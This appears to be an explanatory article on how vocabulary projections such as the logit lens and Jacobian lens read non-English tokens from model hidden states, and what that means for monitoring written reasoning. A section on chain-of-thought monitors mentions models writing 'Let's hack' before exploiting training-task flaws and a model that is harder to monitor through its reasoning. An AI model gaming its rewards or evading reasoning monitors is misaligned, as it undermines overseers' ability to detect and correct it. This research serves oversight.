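# Non-English tokens as internal handles in language models, and what they mean for reading model reasoning

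## Tokens, hidden states and written reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes with long lists of numbers and turns the result into words only at the end. Researchers can translate the numbers into words partway through the computation, and these words are often in a language that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, a model built in China may answer an English question in English while its intermediate numbers translate into Chinese words. Something that looks similar happens in models that write out their reasoning before they answer, where the reasoning sometimes changes language halfway.

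Non-English tokens decoded from a model's hidden states differ from written reasoning in another language, but the two are easy to confuse because both suggest a model that "thinks" in a foreign language. A hidden state is a set of numbers that a researcher translates into tokens, and the translation can mislead. Written reasoning is ordinary text that anyone who knows the language can read, though it may leave out whatever determined the answer.

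### Tokens and the vocabulary

Before a model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, units from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word, a few characters or a single byte, the small unit in which computers store text. *Key Concepts*, the documentation for the Qwen family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization".

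Many vocabularies are built with byte-pair encoding, a procedure first used in data compression. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The program splits a large body of text at the spaces and breaks each piece into bytes. It then counts how often each adjacent pair occurs, merges the most common pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size its designers chose. A string that occurs often enough becomes a single token, so the vocabulary roughly reflects which strings were common in the text used to build it.

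Ordinary byte-pair encoding never merges across a space, as *SuperBPE* (2025) points out, so the English phrase "watch online" can't become one token, however common it is. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the same phrase, 在线观看, can become a single token, and it is one in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues count more than 3,500 tokens of three or more Chinese characters in that vocabulary, including a nine-character one that means "leave something for the master". More than 23% of these long tokens refer to pornography or online gambling, which the researchers take as a sign that such material had polluted the Chinese part of the training text. Qwen's vocabulary has hardly any such tokens.

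Designers also change vocabularies directly. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), the first Qwen models used an existing vocabulary expanded with common Chinese characters and words, along with some from other languages, to about 152,000 tokens. Qwen gives the vocabulary size of a more recent model, Qwen3.6-27B, as 248,320. The builders of a small Chinese-English model instead cut the maximum length of a Chinese token from 16 characters to 5, according to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which would exclude the nine-character phrase above. Meta's original LLaMA covered fewer than a thousand Chinese characters. Its tokenizer broke each of the others into three or four byte tokens, which are also used to spell other scripts, according to *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (2023).

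A method that describes an internal state by naming one token can therefore only name tokens in the model's vocabulary. It may return a whole Chinese phrase in one model and only a fragment of a character in another, and the tokenizers alone may explain the difference. A token's presence in the vocabulary also doesn't show that the model has learned what it means. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain Chinese tokens, it succeeded on 88% of the normal ones but 44% of those from spam and similar material.

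### From hidden state to word

The model represents the token at each position in the text as a vector, or list of numbers, and updates it in stages called layers. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes this vector as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. The vector is usually called the *residual stream*, and its value at one layer is a *hidden state*. Qwen3.6-27B has 64 layers, and each hidden state has 5,120 numbers.

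Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, describe the work of a single layer as an addition:

$$h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + \Delta_\ell, \qquad \Delta_\ell = f_\ell(h_{\ell-1,s} : s \le t)$$

Layer ℓ computes a correction, Δ_ℓ, from the vectors at position *t* and all earlier positions, then adds it to the old vector at position *t* to get the new one.

After the last layer, the model uses the *unembedding matrix*, W_U, to score every token in its vocabulary. The matrix has one row of numbers for each token. To score a token, the model multiplies the hidden state by that token's row, entry by entry, and adds up the products, so a token scores high when the hidden state points in the direction of its row. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the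 results. In Qwen3.6-27B, W_U has 248,320 rows of 5,120 numbers each. Because there are nearly fifty times as many rows as dimensions, the rows cannot all point in unrelated directions, and words that mean the same thing in two languages are natural candidates for overlap.

Nothing in this arithmetic requires the last layer. Hidden states have the same length throughout, so one can take a state from the middle of the model, apply the unembedding matrix to it, and see which tokens come out on top. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, and named it the *logit lens* (a logit is a score before softmax):

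$$\text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, and norm is a rescaling that the model always applies before the unembedding. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, explains that the result is the prediction the model would make if every later layer added nothing. It tests the lens on a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Up to the middle layers, the lens gave fillers such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26 of 34, and "eight" at layer 29. The prompt never mentions a spider, so the lens had picked up an intermediate step.

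The logit lens is the simplest *vocabulary projection*, a method that describes a hidden state by ranking the tokens it points towards. The ranked list is called a *readout*. A readout from a middle layer may not make sense. As nostalgebraist observed, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and compute exactly the same answers, but the lens would return nonsense. Layers only add to the stream, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both seem to discourage such rotations, but only partly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens failed to give plausible predictions on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and cautions that the same feature may look different from one layer to the next. Later methods such as the Jacobian lens try to correct for that drift. Even when a lens works, a hidden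 state may hold information that no ranking of words expresses, as nostalgebraist noted from the start.

A toy example shows how little can decide the language of a readout. Suppose a model's hidden states are pairs of numbers and its vocabulary has three tokens, including 大, Chinese for "big". The example omits normalization and uses the hidden state (2, 1).

| Token | Row in W_U | Score | Probability | Probability if the hidden state were (2, 0) |
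|---|---|---|---|---|
| big | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 大 | (0.9, 0.3) | 2.1 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| cat | (-1, 0.5) | -1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The score for 大 is 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.3 = 2.1, which puts it first by 0.1. The first number in the hidden state, 2, makes up most of it and favours both "big" and 大 over "cat", so it could fairly be called the concept of bigness. The language depends on the second, smaller number. 大 leads whenever the second number is more than a third of the first, so at (2, 0.6) the top token would be "big". Someone who looked only at top tokens would see a switch from Chinese to English, although the hidden state had barely changed.

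Researchers test whether a direction matters by *steering*, which means adding the direction to the residual stream, or subtracting it, to see how the model's behaviour changes. In the toy model, subtracting the row for 大 from the hidden state leaves (1.1, 0.7). The score for 大 falls from 2.1 to 1.2, but the score for "big" falls by the same amount, from 2.0 to 1.1, and the probability of "cat" rises from 0.01 to 0.07. The two falls are exactly equal only because of the numbers chosen here, but the overlap between the rows for 大 and "big" is not an accident of those numbers. If a real model produced less text about size after such an intervention, that would be good evidence that the direction matters to its behaviour, but no evidence that it matters that the word is Chinese.

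### Written reasoning and its monitors

A *chain of thought* (CoT) is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. According to Qwen, the Qwen3.5 models produce one by default, between an opening and a closing marker.

The written reasoning is part of the model's computation. In a standard transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward to later positions, and it can get from a late layer back to an early one only when the model writes a token and then reads it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the written text, which works as a kind of memory. They do not conclude that the text is complete. Some of the reasoning can stay in the hidden states, possibly including the part a reader most wants to see.

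Developers train models to reason this way with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, humans don't need to grade them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek's work as an influential case.

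*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the model R1-Zero with a reward that had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right markers. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 attempts have the right format and 4 have the right answer, each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about -0.58, and the update shifts the model towards whatever the correct attempts did. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward did not depend on the language of the reasoning, and R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning.

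A *CoT monitor* is a person, model or filter that reads the chain of thought for signs of unwanted behaviour. Korbak and colleagues mostly have in mind an automated system that flags suspicious cases. A developer can then block the response or examine it more closely. Monitors can detect unwanted behaviour because models often state their intentions openly. Some models wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their training tasks.

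*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for monitoring a model by reading its chain of thought. The model must write its reasoning out and need to do so for complex tasks, the text must be in readable human language, it must reflect the actual computation, the monitor must catch the harm, and reading the text must reveal more than watching the model's actions would. A change of language most obviously affects readability. It has no fixed relation to *faithfulness*, the degree to which a chain of thought reports what determined the answer, so a chain in Chinese may be faithful while one in plain English is made up to fit the answer. For this reason, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow the text and whether it contains all the necessary steps, and leaves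 faithfulness to other tests.

Written reasoning is also becoming less informative in some of the strongest models. Davies and Bearman cite OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models, and that it can do many more tasks without one. A monitor would have to use hidden states for those tasks, and the language of the readout then becomes a practical problem.

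### Three claims that need separate evidence

When people say that a model thinks in Chinese, or in English, they may mean any of three things:

1. A vocabulary projection of the model's hidden state returns a word in that language.
2. Changing the hidden state along that word's direction changes what the model does.
3. The model writes its reasoning in that language.

A word can show up in a readout and have no effect on what the model does. The unembedding matrix is applied at the end of the model, while earlier layers read the residual stream through their own weights, which may not pick up the component that put the word at the top of the list. *J-Space* therefore asks for evidence that the representation has a causal role and that the model uses the same one in different contexts, as well as a way to identify the concept. Without that evidence, the word may still be useful as a label.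 An *internal handle* is a token whose direction labels a concept or operation the model is using, and it takes an experiment to find out whether changing the activation along that direction has any effect.

Even if the experiment succeeds and steering along the Chinese word's direction changes the answer, the model may still write only English, because the later layers keep adding to the stream. In the toy model, suppose they add (0.5, -0.8) to the hidden state (2, 1). The final state is then (2.5, 0.2), which gives "big" a score of 2.5 and 大 a score of 2.31. The most likely next word is now English, even though the readout before this addition was Chinese.

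The inference fails in the other direction too. Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2, a Meta model trained mostly on English, a list of French words with their Chinese translations, leaving out the last translation, for "fleur". The model correctly filled in 花, but the logit lens decoded its middle layers as "flower".

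## Which language appears in a model's middle layers

The "flower" readout comes from the first study to test whether a language model has a *pivot language*, a language whose words appear in middle-layer readouts while the model works in another. Wendler and colleagues tested all three sizes of Llama-2, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers. English made up 89.7% of the training text and Chinese 0.13%, which still came to 2.6 billion tokens.

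### Llama-2's detour through English

A token doesn't always belong to one language. "An" is common in English, French and German, for example. Wendler and colleagues therefore needed prompts with one obvious next word whose language could be identified from its token. They searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words that occupy a single token and have a single-token English translation, and found 139. For German, French and Russian, they translated the same words and dropped any that began with the same token as the English word. The probability of "Chinese" at a given layer is the probability that the logit lens assigns to the Chinese token, and likewise for English. The two need not add up to one, because the lens may also assign probability to other tokens.

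The researchers put these words into three kinds of prompt, none of them in English. A translation prompt is a word list like the one that ended with "fleur". A repetition prompt has the same layout but repeats each word in the same language. A cloze prompt describes a word, such as "ball", and leaves a gap where the word belongs.

In the largest model, the readouts went through three phases. Up to layer 40, the lens produced no suitable word in any language. Its probabilities were spread almost evenly over the vocabulary, with an entropy of about 14 bits, compared with 15 for an even spread over 32,000 tokens. From layer 41 to layer 70, the entropy was one or two bits and the English word was the most probable. In the last ten layers, the Chinese word was the most probable. The smaller models went through the same phases in the same order, and so did Mistral-7B in a first check.

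Repetition in Chinese was an exception, because the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer is the reason. All of their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones, and the detour through English seemed weaker in languages with tokens for whole words.

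It would be natural to conclude that Llama-2 translates into English, works out the answer and translates back. Wendler and colleagues resist this, because of a quantity they call token energy:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\,\lVert \hat{U}h \rVert^2 / \lVert h \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{v^2}\,\lVert \hat{U}\hat{U}^\top \rVert_F^2}$$

Here *h* is the hidden state, *v* is the number of tokens and Û is the unembedding matrix with every row scaled to length one. The numerator is the average squared cosine between the hidden state and the token rows, and the denominator is the same average among the token rows. A hidden state at right angles to every row would score 0, while the rows' own squared scores average 1. In the largest model the energy stayed at about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%, just as Chinese replaced English. So while the lens gave English words high probability, much of the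 hidden state lay in directions that hardly affect the lens's output.

On their account, the middle layers work in a "concept space". A hidden state there represents a concept, along with the context and the output language. It lies near the rows of all the words for that concept, much as bigness in the toy model favoured both "big" and 大. The English words are nearest because the model was trained on so much English. English would then be a pivot in meaning more than in vocabulary.

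### How training moves the pivot

If English comes first because of the training text, changing the mix of languages in that text should change the readout. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* on Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp, which are the same size and have 40 layers each. Swallow is Llama-2 after further training on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from the start on equal amounts of English and Japanese. The researchers used 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese, chosen so that the Japanese and Chinese forms differed. Many of the words take several tokens, so they fed each word in token by token and multiplied the lens probabilities.

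When the answer was Japanese, Llama-2's middle layers decoded to English and Swallow's to a mixture of English and Japanese. LLM-jp's decoded mainly to Japanese, with almost no English in the repetition and cloze tasks. Zhong and colleagues then tested French and Chinese, which were rare in the training text of Swallow and LLM-jp. LLM-jp's middle layers favoured Japanese when the answer was Chinese and English when it was French, so the intermediate language depended on the output language as well as the training data. Swallow's middle layers showed both English and Japanese throughout, with English ahead. In translation between French and Chinese, however, Swallow's Japanese signal was stronger when the target was French, which doesn't fit the pattern. Zhong and colleagues suggest that French–Chinese word pairs in the training data may be responsible, but say this is hard to verify.

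To see how Swallow gets from the pivot language to the output language, they also took 30 pairs of English and Japanese words, subtracted the hidden state at layer 26 from the one at layer 40, and averaged the differences. Adding this average vector at layer 26 changed the top tokens from English to Japanese. Only a few of the 5,120 dimensions changed much. For these words, at least, much of what the later layers did amounted to a fixed shift from English to Japanese.

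Zhong, Liu and colleagues extended their work to Chinese, French and Arabic in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (2025). For each language, they compared a model adapted from an English-centred one with a model trained on a balanced mixture. In cloze tasks, the balanced models relied mainly on the language they specialised in. French was a partial exception, perhaps because some of the English test words are also French words. Most of the adapted models still relied mainly on English. Claire-Mistral, for example, was further trained only on French, yet French words remained improbable in its middle layers during translation.

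In balanced models, translation could involve two pivot languages. Words from the pivot closer to the source language rose in probability first, then words from the pivot closer to the target, and finally words from the target language. Zhong and colleagues call this a "probabilistic cascade".

A pivot might also affect what a model answers. When asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama-2 had English in its middle layers and wrongly answered 英語 ("English"). Swallow and LLM-jp reached "Japanese" at much earlier layers and answered correctly. Across 49 such questions, Llama-2 leaned towards the American answer through most of its middle layers. But the Japanese models also learned from far more text about Japan, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the pivot from the effect of knowing more about Japan.

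Cohere's Aya-23 was trained on a more even mixture of 23 languages. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared its 8-billion-parameter version with Llama 3.1-8B, whose training text was about 8% multilingual, and with Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a Chinese adaptation of Llama-2. The researchers ran 54 translation tasks involving 13 languages and added up the lens probabilities of all the synonyms in each language. When Aya translated from English to Chinese, several languages appeared in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither source nor target. Llama 3.1 showed little except English until its final layers. In Chinese-LLaMA-2, Chinese was the dominant language in most layers even though the input was English, so adaptation can displace English more thoroughly than it did in Swallow.

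Across all tasks, Aya's readouts differed significantly from Llama's for 8 of the 13 languages. Being the output language had a significant effect for 12 languages, but being the input language had one for only 7. English was still the most probable language in Aya, so an even mixture seems to weaken the English pivot without removing it.

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, found a similar gradient in translations between non-English languages. English words competed strongly in Llama-2-7B, less in Aya-23-8B, and least in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three, where the target language also took over earlier. They caution that other ways of assigning a language to the same hidden states give different answers.

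### Code, images and steering through English

The pivot also appears when the input is not in a human language. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that a model represents inputs with the same meaning close together in its middle layers, whatever their form. They borrow the idea from a theory of the brain in which a central hub combines information from the different senses. They also propose that words from the model's dominant training language are the easiest labels to decode from this shared space.

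Wu and colleagues first compared 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. In the middle layers of all four models tested, a sentence's representation was closer to that of its translation than to that of an unrelated sentence. When Llama-3 read Chinese Wikipedia text, its hidden states after layer 17 and until layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next token than to the Chinese token itself. In Baichuan-2, which they class as mainly Chinese, English text decoded to Chinese in the middle layers. BLOOM, whose training text was fairly balanced across languages, had no clear pivot language, and its nearest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. BLOOM still represented translations similarly, so a model can evidently share meanings across languages even when the logit lens doesn't decode them into words.

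Python code gave similar results. Across 6,923 commas in lists of values, Llama-2's middle layers favoured the English word "and" over the value that came next. Inside a function call, they tended to favour the name of the argument, such as "end", over the value the program needed there. Arithmetic expressions also decoded to English words. In LLaVA, a model that accepts images, the nearest token to a patch of pure colour was the correct English colour word in more than 20% of cases at some layers. That is well above chance for a whole vocabulary, but the nearest token was usually something else.

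To test whether the shared space affects behaviour, Wu and colleagues intervened with English words:

- In Python, `range(end)` counts up to a number and `range(start, end)` also states where to begin. The researchers subtracted the unembedding row for "end" from the row for "start" and added the result to Llama-2's hidden state at the opening bracket. At the best strength, the model switched from the one-argument form to `range(0, end)` in 67% of 159 calls.
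- They showed an image model, Chameleon, two colours at once and replaced the hidden states of one with the difference between the English words for a new colour and the old one. The model then had to name both the new colour and the untouched one. It did so in more than 80% of 48 cases when they intervened at the best layer.
- They added the difference between "Good" and "Bad" while Llama-3 continued Spanish and Chinese texts. The average sentiment of the Spanish continuations rose from 0.143 to 0.159, compared with 0.175 for the Spanish words "Bueno" and "Malo". For Chinese it went from 0.178 to 0.179 with the English words and fell to 0.153 with the Chinese ones, which was the wrong direction.

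The code and colour results are good evidence that directions taken from English words can change what a model does with other kinds of input. The sentiment results are much weaker evidence, because all the shifts were smaller than the standard deviation across ten runs. We can infer little from them about whether English words steer a model as well as words in the language of the text.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue more firmly for English as the language of the middle layers. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared among the tokens decoded by the logit lens. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but function words such as "du" and "le" did not. In general, nouns and verbs appeared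 in English first more often than function words did.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, the average share of words with an English equivalent in the readout was lower for models that officially cover more languages. It was 70% for Gemma-2-27B (one language), 68% for Mixtral-8x22B (five), 55% for Llama-3.1-70B (eight) and 50% for Aya-23-35B (23). For Aya writing Mandarin, it was 41%. Some of these matches mean little, since words such as "water" are spelled the same in Dutch and English. The number of languages can't explain all the differences between models, because Mixtral and Llama both had plenty of French and German in training and still differed in those languages. Schut and colleagues suggest that model size may also matter.

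They then steered the models towards 72 target words, using directions computed from sentences in different languages. English directions worked best overall, even better than directions from the language the model was writing. They argue that every language should work about equally well in a fully shared concept space. But English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of a concept because these models know English best, which would produce the same advantage even in a concept space that isn't tied to any language.

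Another experiment by Schut and colleagues suggests that languages share representations in the model. They blended the hidden states for "capital of Canada" and its Dutch equivalent. The blend's accuracy generally fell between the accuracies for the two languages, while the language of the answer changed, with a tilt towards English. This is roughly the result one would expect if each state were the sum of a component for Ottawa and a component for its language. Schut and colleagues suggest that their disagreement with Wendler and colleagues may come partly from the tasks, since choosing a single word differs from writing freely. A model may also encode a concept in several ways and use only some of them when it writes.

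### Separate languages in larger models

Larger models may depend less on a shared space. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave multiple-choice questions to three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. One of their three question sets covers 122 languages. The models had to answer with a letter. Meanwhile the researchers used the logit lens to compare the text of the answer choices in the language of the question with the same choices in English:

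$$\log \frac{p(\text{choices in the question's language})}{p(\text{choices in English})}$$

A value below zero means that English is ahead. The value was below zero in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and of Qwen 2.5 3B. In Gemma 2 27B, the language of the question was ahead from layer 22 onwards. A plot of the hidden states for 50 questions showed a similar difference between the Gemma models. In the 9B model, most languages overlapped between layers 18 and 38, but low-resource languages such as Yoruba remained separate. In the 27B model, the overlap was partial and ended around layer 26, after which the states clustered by language.

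The larger models were also more accurate, so separate representations don't prevent good performance. But within a single model, languages with less English in the readout tended to have lower accuracy. On one set of commonsense questions in ten languages, the correlation was about -0.9 for every size of Qwen. Training data could explain this even if separation does no harm, since a model may both represent a language it has rarely seen separately and answer less accurately in it.

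Steering is a better test. Lim and colleagues averaged the difference between hidden states for English questions and for the same questions in another language, then added the average while the model processed new questions, to steer it towards English. This made Gemma 2 2B more accurate, most of all when they added two to three times the average, and steering away from English made it less accurate. Larger models gained less. Steering could make Qwen 2.5 32B's answers more consistent with its English ones but less accurate. Moving towards the shared space therefore helps a small model, but a large one may store useful knowledge separately in other languages.

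These results seem to contradict those of Schut and colleagues, who found more English in Gemma-2-27B than in any of their other models, but the two studies measured different things. Schut and colleagues checked whether an English equivalent appeared at all while the model wrote freely. Lim and colleagues measured which language had the higher probability, and their prompts already contained the answer choices in the language of the question, which may have favoured that language. An English word can appear in some layers and still be less probable than its non-English equivalent in others.

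Increasing a model's size does not always separate its languages. Llama-2 went through English at 70 billion parameters much as it did at 7 billion, and Wu and colleagues also found very similar trends in their small and large models. Whether a larger model has multiple languages to separate probably depends on the mix of languages in its training data.

### Reasoning models in eleven languages

These studies all concern models that answer or continue a text directly. A model that writes out its reasoning could do the work in the language it is writing. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined three Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek had trained on output from its reasoning model R1. They used 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and a harder set from the AIME competition. To keep the written reasoning in the language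 of the problem, they began it with a short phrase in that language.

They then cut the reasoning off at different points, in steps of 10% for the school problems, and made the model answer at once. A correct answer after a small part of the reasoning may mean that the model had already worked it out internally. It may also mean that the answer was already in the text. Their latent reasoning score corrects for that:

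$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1 - g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

Here *r* is the fraction of the reasoning that the model keeps, *a(r)* is the share of problems it then gets right, and *g(r)* is the share of those in which the visible text already contains the answer. If a model solves 60% of the problems from the first tenth of its reasoning, and a quarter of those solutions were already written down, that point contributes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. These are the scores on the school problems for four of the languages:

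| Model size | English | Chinese | Thai | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 14B | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 32B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

In English, French and Chinese, the 32B model got about 20% of the school problems right on the first attempt without any written reasoning. On the competition problems the effect nearly disappeared, and even the 32B model scored only 0.06 in English.

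Some of the early answers came from memory, but probably not most of them. Liu and colleagues took the problems that the models could solve without written reasoning and changed one number in each. The models still gave the old answer in roughly 30% of cases, although about a tenth of the edits had not changed the correct answer. When the researchers rephrased the problems but kept the numbers, the models usually got more than 70% right.

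To see whether the languages share an internal route, Liu and colleagues used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct answer across layers. For a given model, the curves were very similar in all 11 languages. This shows that the answer emerges at similar depths, but it can't show that English words are involved, because the answers were numbers written identically in each language.

They also compared the hidden states for each problem with those for its English version. German, Chinese and Russian were close to English, while Japanese and Telugu were further away. German stayed close even on problems the model got wrong, which suggests that the similarity didn't come only from sharing the same correct answer. Thai was closer to English when the model answered correctly. Swahili was further from English whether the answer was right or wrong, and relatively closer to the other languages.

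Liu and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning tends towards an English-centred pathway, especially in languages with a lot of training data. The similarity between those languages' hidden states and the English ones is well supported, but it doesn't show that English is at the centre. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so if the German states are close to the English ones, the English states are equally close to the German ones. They found that German was closer to English than to the other languages on average, but that average includes Swahili and Telugu, which would lower it. A space shared by all the languages with a lot of training data, with none at its centre, could produce the same pattern.

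## How the Jacobian lens finds a word for a hidden state

Most of the readouts described so far come from the logit lens, which can go wrong when later layers change how the model encodes a concept. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a correction called the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It ranks tokens by how strongly a hidden state tends to make the model say them, next or later in the text. Researchers can also use the same mathematics to edit hidden states and test whether a word in a readout affects the answer.

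### From a small change to a list of words

Suppose one number in the hidden state at layer ℓ and position *t* goes up slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final layer at position *t* and at later positions, because each layer lets a position read from earlier ones. For a small enough change, the effect is proportional to the size of the change, so a grid of slopes, called the Jacobian, can describe it. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the change in the *i*-th number at the final layer per unit of change in the *j*-th number at layer ℓ. In Qwen3.6-27B, the grid would have 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns.

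The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever that prompt is doing with the concept. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like that used in pretraining:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{p,\;t \le t'}\;\frac{\partial z^{(p)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(p)}_{\ell,t}}$$

Here *h* is the hidden state at layer ℓ and *z* is the one at the final layer, both for prompt *p*. The change happens at position *t*, and *t′* is the position where the researchers measure its effect, which is either the same or later. The mean covers all such pairs of positions and all prompts. The result is one matrix per layer, which anyone with access to the model can compute once and reuse. To read a hidden state, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual last steps:

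$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

In the toy model with the tokens "big" and 大, the hidden state was (2, 1), and the logit lens ranked 大 first, with a score of 2.1 against 2.0 for "big". Suppose the later layers on average keep the first number and halve the second, so that J_ℓ turns (2, 1) into (2, 0.5). The score for "big" is still 2.0, but the score for 大 falls to 1.95, so the Jacobian lens ranks "big" first. The language of a readout can therefore depend on the lens as well as the hidden state.

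Each token also has a direction at each layer, given by its row in the product W_U J_ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues call this the token's J-lens vector. In the toy model, the J-lens vector for 大 is (0.9, 0.15), while its row in the unembedding matrix is (0.9, 0.3).

Computing J_ℓ takes one backward pass, the calculation that finds the slopes, for each dimension of the residual stream and each prompt. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used for most of the experiments, a lens fitted on just 10 prompts beat the older lenses, and more data brought only modest gains. The researchers measured the effects at that model's second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise.

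It isn't obvious that such an average should mean anything. As Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out, an average of many Jacobians need not behave like any one of them. They show which directions survive the averaging. For a direction *v* of length one,

$$\lVert J_\ell v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

where *a* is the average size of the direction's effect on the final layer, ρ_τ is how steady the effect is from one later token to the next, and ρ_c is how similar it is across contexts. The last two lie between 0 and 1. A direction with an effect of size 10, a steadiness of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.5 would score 4.5. Another with an effect twice as large but a similarity of only 0.1 would score 1.8. The J-lens thus favours concepts that persist through a passage and have much the same effect everywhere, and it may miss a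 direction that matters a great deal but does something different in each context.

### Why the older lenses miss intermediate steps

The logit lens is the J-lens with J_ℓ replaced by the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The identity is a good approximation near the end of the model, where little processing remains, so the two lenses agree closely there but diverge in lower layers. On one prompt whose answer was "red", the J-lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively higher layers of Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens returned "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below them.

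Much of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from measuring effects on later tokens as well as at the current position. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the research, explains this with an example in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts about him, including his connection to basketball, before it is clear which fact it will need. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word, but it could plausibly appear later. Versions of the J-lens that measured effects only at the same position did only slightly better than the logit lens on Anthropic's tests.

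The *tuned lens* also applies a linear map at each layer, but it can return the answer too early because the map is trained to reproduce the model's final prediction. On the Mars prompt, it returned "red" from layer 38 (on a scale of 0 to 100), well before the other lenses. "Mars" also appeared at some layers, but ranked lower. Nanda attributes this to the difference between correlation and slope. A hidden state about Mars usually precedes an answer about Mars, so a trained map learns to guess the answer. The Jacobian describes the effect of a change too small to set off the further processing that leads to the answer, so it stays closer to what the hidden state already contains.

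Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses more systematically using six sets of prompts, each requiring an intermediate concept that was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked the concept higher than the older lenses did on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was large on multilingual prompts and modest on two-step factual questions. Removing the concept's J-lens vector from the hidden state disturbed the answers to two-step questions about twice as much as removing the corresponding vector identified by either older lens.

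The ranking reversed when the task was to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worst at most layers, behind even the logit lens. Poor next-token prediction is not a flaw in a tool meant to find intermediate steps, but it matters when judging attempts to replicate the results.

### The workspace layers

In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model. From about 38% to 92% of the depth, they show concepts that often stay near the top of the list over many tokens. Gurnee and colleagues call these the *workspace layers*, after a theory that the brain broadcasts a small set of mental contents to many specialised processes. In the last few layers, the readouts become predictions of the next token. When the model copied a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, the readout partway through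 the word "crookedly" was "orange" in the workspace layers and "edly" in the final layers.

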